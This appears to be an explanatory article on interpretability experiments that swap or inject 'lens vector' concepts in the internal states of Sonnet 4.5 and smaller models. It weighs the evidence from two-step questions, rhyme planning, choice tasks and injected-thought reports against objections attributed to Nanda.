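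Most of their models are tiny and purpose-built, so the results don't show how Claude or Qwen answers two-step questions. One could run a similar test on the J-space by copying content from "The main language of China is" into "The capital of France is". The answer would be "Paris" if the copy had no effect, "Chinese" if it carried over the old answer, and "Beijing" if the model used the copied concept of China to answer the new question.

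### One swap and many questions

Some of the Claude experiments come close to this design because they use the same swap with different questions. The Anthropic team replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer for China each time, which would not be possible if the vector carried only one finished answer.

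The result was less reliable across all 192 trials on countries, months, animals and number words. The intended answer came first in 76 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Number words may have done worst because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its directions for them don't match the lens vectors for number tokens.

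The swap from France to China also worked in *JLence*. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, it changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Mandarin, the continent to Asia and the currency to the renminbi. But it also raised the probability of Beijing as Germany's capital to 0.72, so it seems to have replaced something more like "European country" than "France". The swap didn't carry over to Germany in Qwen2.5-7B, where that probability stayed around 0.005. Nanda's objection is also hardest to dismiss for countries, since Beijing, Mandarin and Asia could all lie close to one general direction for China.

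Replacing "Spanish" with "French" is more revealing because it changed some outputs and not others. It changed the name of the language, the famous author, the word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the currency before the euro (from the peseta to the franc), but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The change to "Bonjour" doesn't fit the idea that the swapped word is a draft that later layers discard, because neither "Spanish" nor "French" is a candidate answer when the question is how to say "hello". The unchanged continuation alone would fit that idea.

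However, the Anthropic team made this swap at the tokens of the question. The passage was still in Spanish, and so were the model's own words once it started writing. A model that continues a text by following the preceding words would hardly need the altered content. In *JLence*, a similar intervention made the models name French as the language, but it also made them continue the text in fluent French. The results may differ because small models use one direction both to name a language and to write in it. The two interventions may also have differed in strength or in the positions they changed.

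In the line-length experiment, the team replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. When asked for the length of the line, Sonnet 4.5 then answered "65" instead of "46". When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "S" instead of "F". It still broke the line in the same place, but the readouts in that task contained almost no numbers, so there was little to swap.

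The change from "F" to "S" is some of the best evidence against the simplest objection to these experiments, that adding a lens vector just makes its word more likely to appear. The model never wrote a number in that task. It apparently used the number to work out a letter, and the letter matched the number the researchers had put in.

### Planned words and planned choices

The two-step questions test concepts that never appear in the text, while in the couplet about the soldier, the word "fight" appears only at the end of the line. When the team swapped "fight" for "light" at every position, Sonnet 4.5 ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word influenced the word before it. Anthropic's earlier work on "rabbit" and "habit" found the same thing with a different method. Nanda infers that the model also computes which word would lead naturally to the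 planned ending.

Adding "light" to the state could make "morning" more likely just because the two words are closely related in meaning, which would explain part of this result without a plan for the end of the line. A better test would use a replacement rhyme unrelated in meaning to the word before it. Nanda's group could not replicate the poetry results in Qwen, so the evidence from lens swaps is limited to one couplet in one model.

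A plan can also be a choice of action. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to answer with one letter. At the final full stop of the prompt, the readout contained "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy case and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. When they swapped these readout words between the two cases, the answer changed from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one.

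Nanda finds this example particularly convincing and has no good alternative explanation. None of the words is a possible answer, and the model has to combine "switch" with its last choice to get "B". However, since the series ended in A, "switch" always meant B, and the model could have linked the two directly. The case would be stronger if the same swap produced the opposite letter when the series ended in B.

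### Naming a concept on request

The swaps above show that lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might do so equally well. To test this, the Anthropic team split each concept vector it had made from "Tell me about" prompts into a J-space component (a combination of 16 lens vectors) and a remainder. Then, in the task where the model thinks of an item from a category and names it, the team swapped the model's item for another, such as soccer for rugby, and counted how often the new item reached the top five outputs.

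| Vectors used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The contrast is striking because the J-space component contains only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance, but it needs two qualifications. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, although the remainder is naturally nearly four times as long as the J-space component. The test therefore compares the effects of equal amounts, not how much each part contributes in normal use. Second, lens vectors are defined as the directions that make the model produce particular words, so their effect on which word it produces is not very surprising.

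A similar test on two-step questions avoids the second problem, because the swapped concept isn't the answer. For each intermediate concept, the team averaged the model's states over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this part changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for pure lens vectors. Swapping the rest of the vector worked 28 percent of the time.

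Much of that 28 percent came through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space content at its original values in every layer, the success rate of the remainder fell to 6 percent. Later layers evidently used the remainder to write the new concept into the J-space. This is good evidence that the model uses the J-space to produce its answer. It also confirms that an ordinary transformer can rebuild a concept from the rest of the state, so removing J-space content at a single layer may have little effect.

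#### Injected thoughts

Injection adds a concept that nothing in the context suggests. The idea for the "lightning" experiment came from a run without injection. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already among the top readout words at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, and the model seemed to be taking its answer from that position.

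With the injected vector, Sonnet 4.5 said "lightning" only where its answer had to name the thought, as expected of a concept that isn't tied to a particular position in the output. It is less clear that the model detects anything, because if the injection only made "lightning" more likely, the word would still appear only where a noun for a thought fits grammatically. Here too, the J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as well as pure lens vectors, while the rest of each vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

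The effect of injecting a concept also depends on the model. Wang and Reid tested two looped models and found that only Ouro could name injected concepts. Huginn never named one in 97 attempts, although swapping a concept it had computed itself changed its report 98 percent of the time. Wang and Reid think the difference may be due to Ouro's training, which rewards it for having a readable prediction at the end of every loop.

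Nanda is more sceptical of interventions on longer responses. An ablation may only stop the model from writing a certain word, and the absence of that word then changes the rest of the response. The Anthropic team's experiment on reports of experience has this problem. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors between layers 38 and 54, Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, while random changes of the same size had little effect. But "thinking" was in the top ten at 58 percent of the positions and layers they examined, and "feeling" at 17 percent. Removing those vectors could make the model avoid such words without otherwise changing how it arrives at its answer. Single-token answers such as "6" and "S" are better evidence, because the model has written nothing beforehand that could have influenced them.
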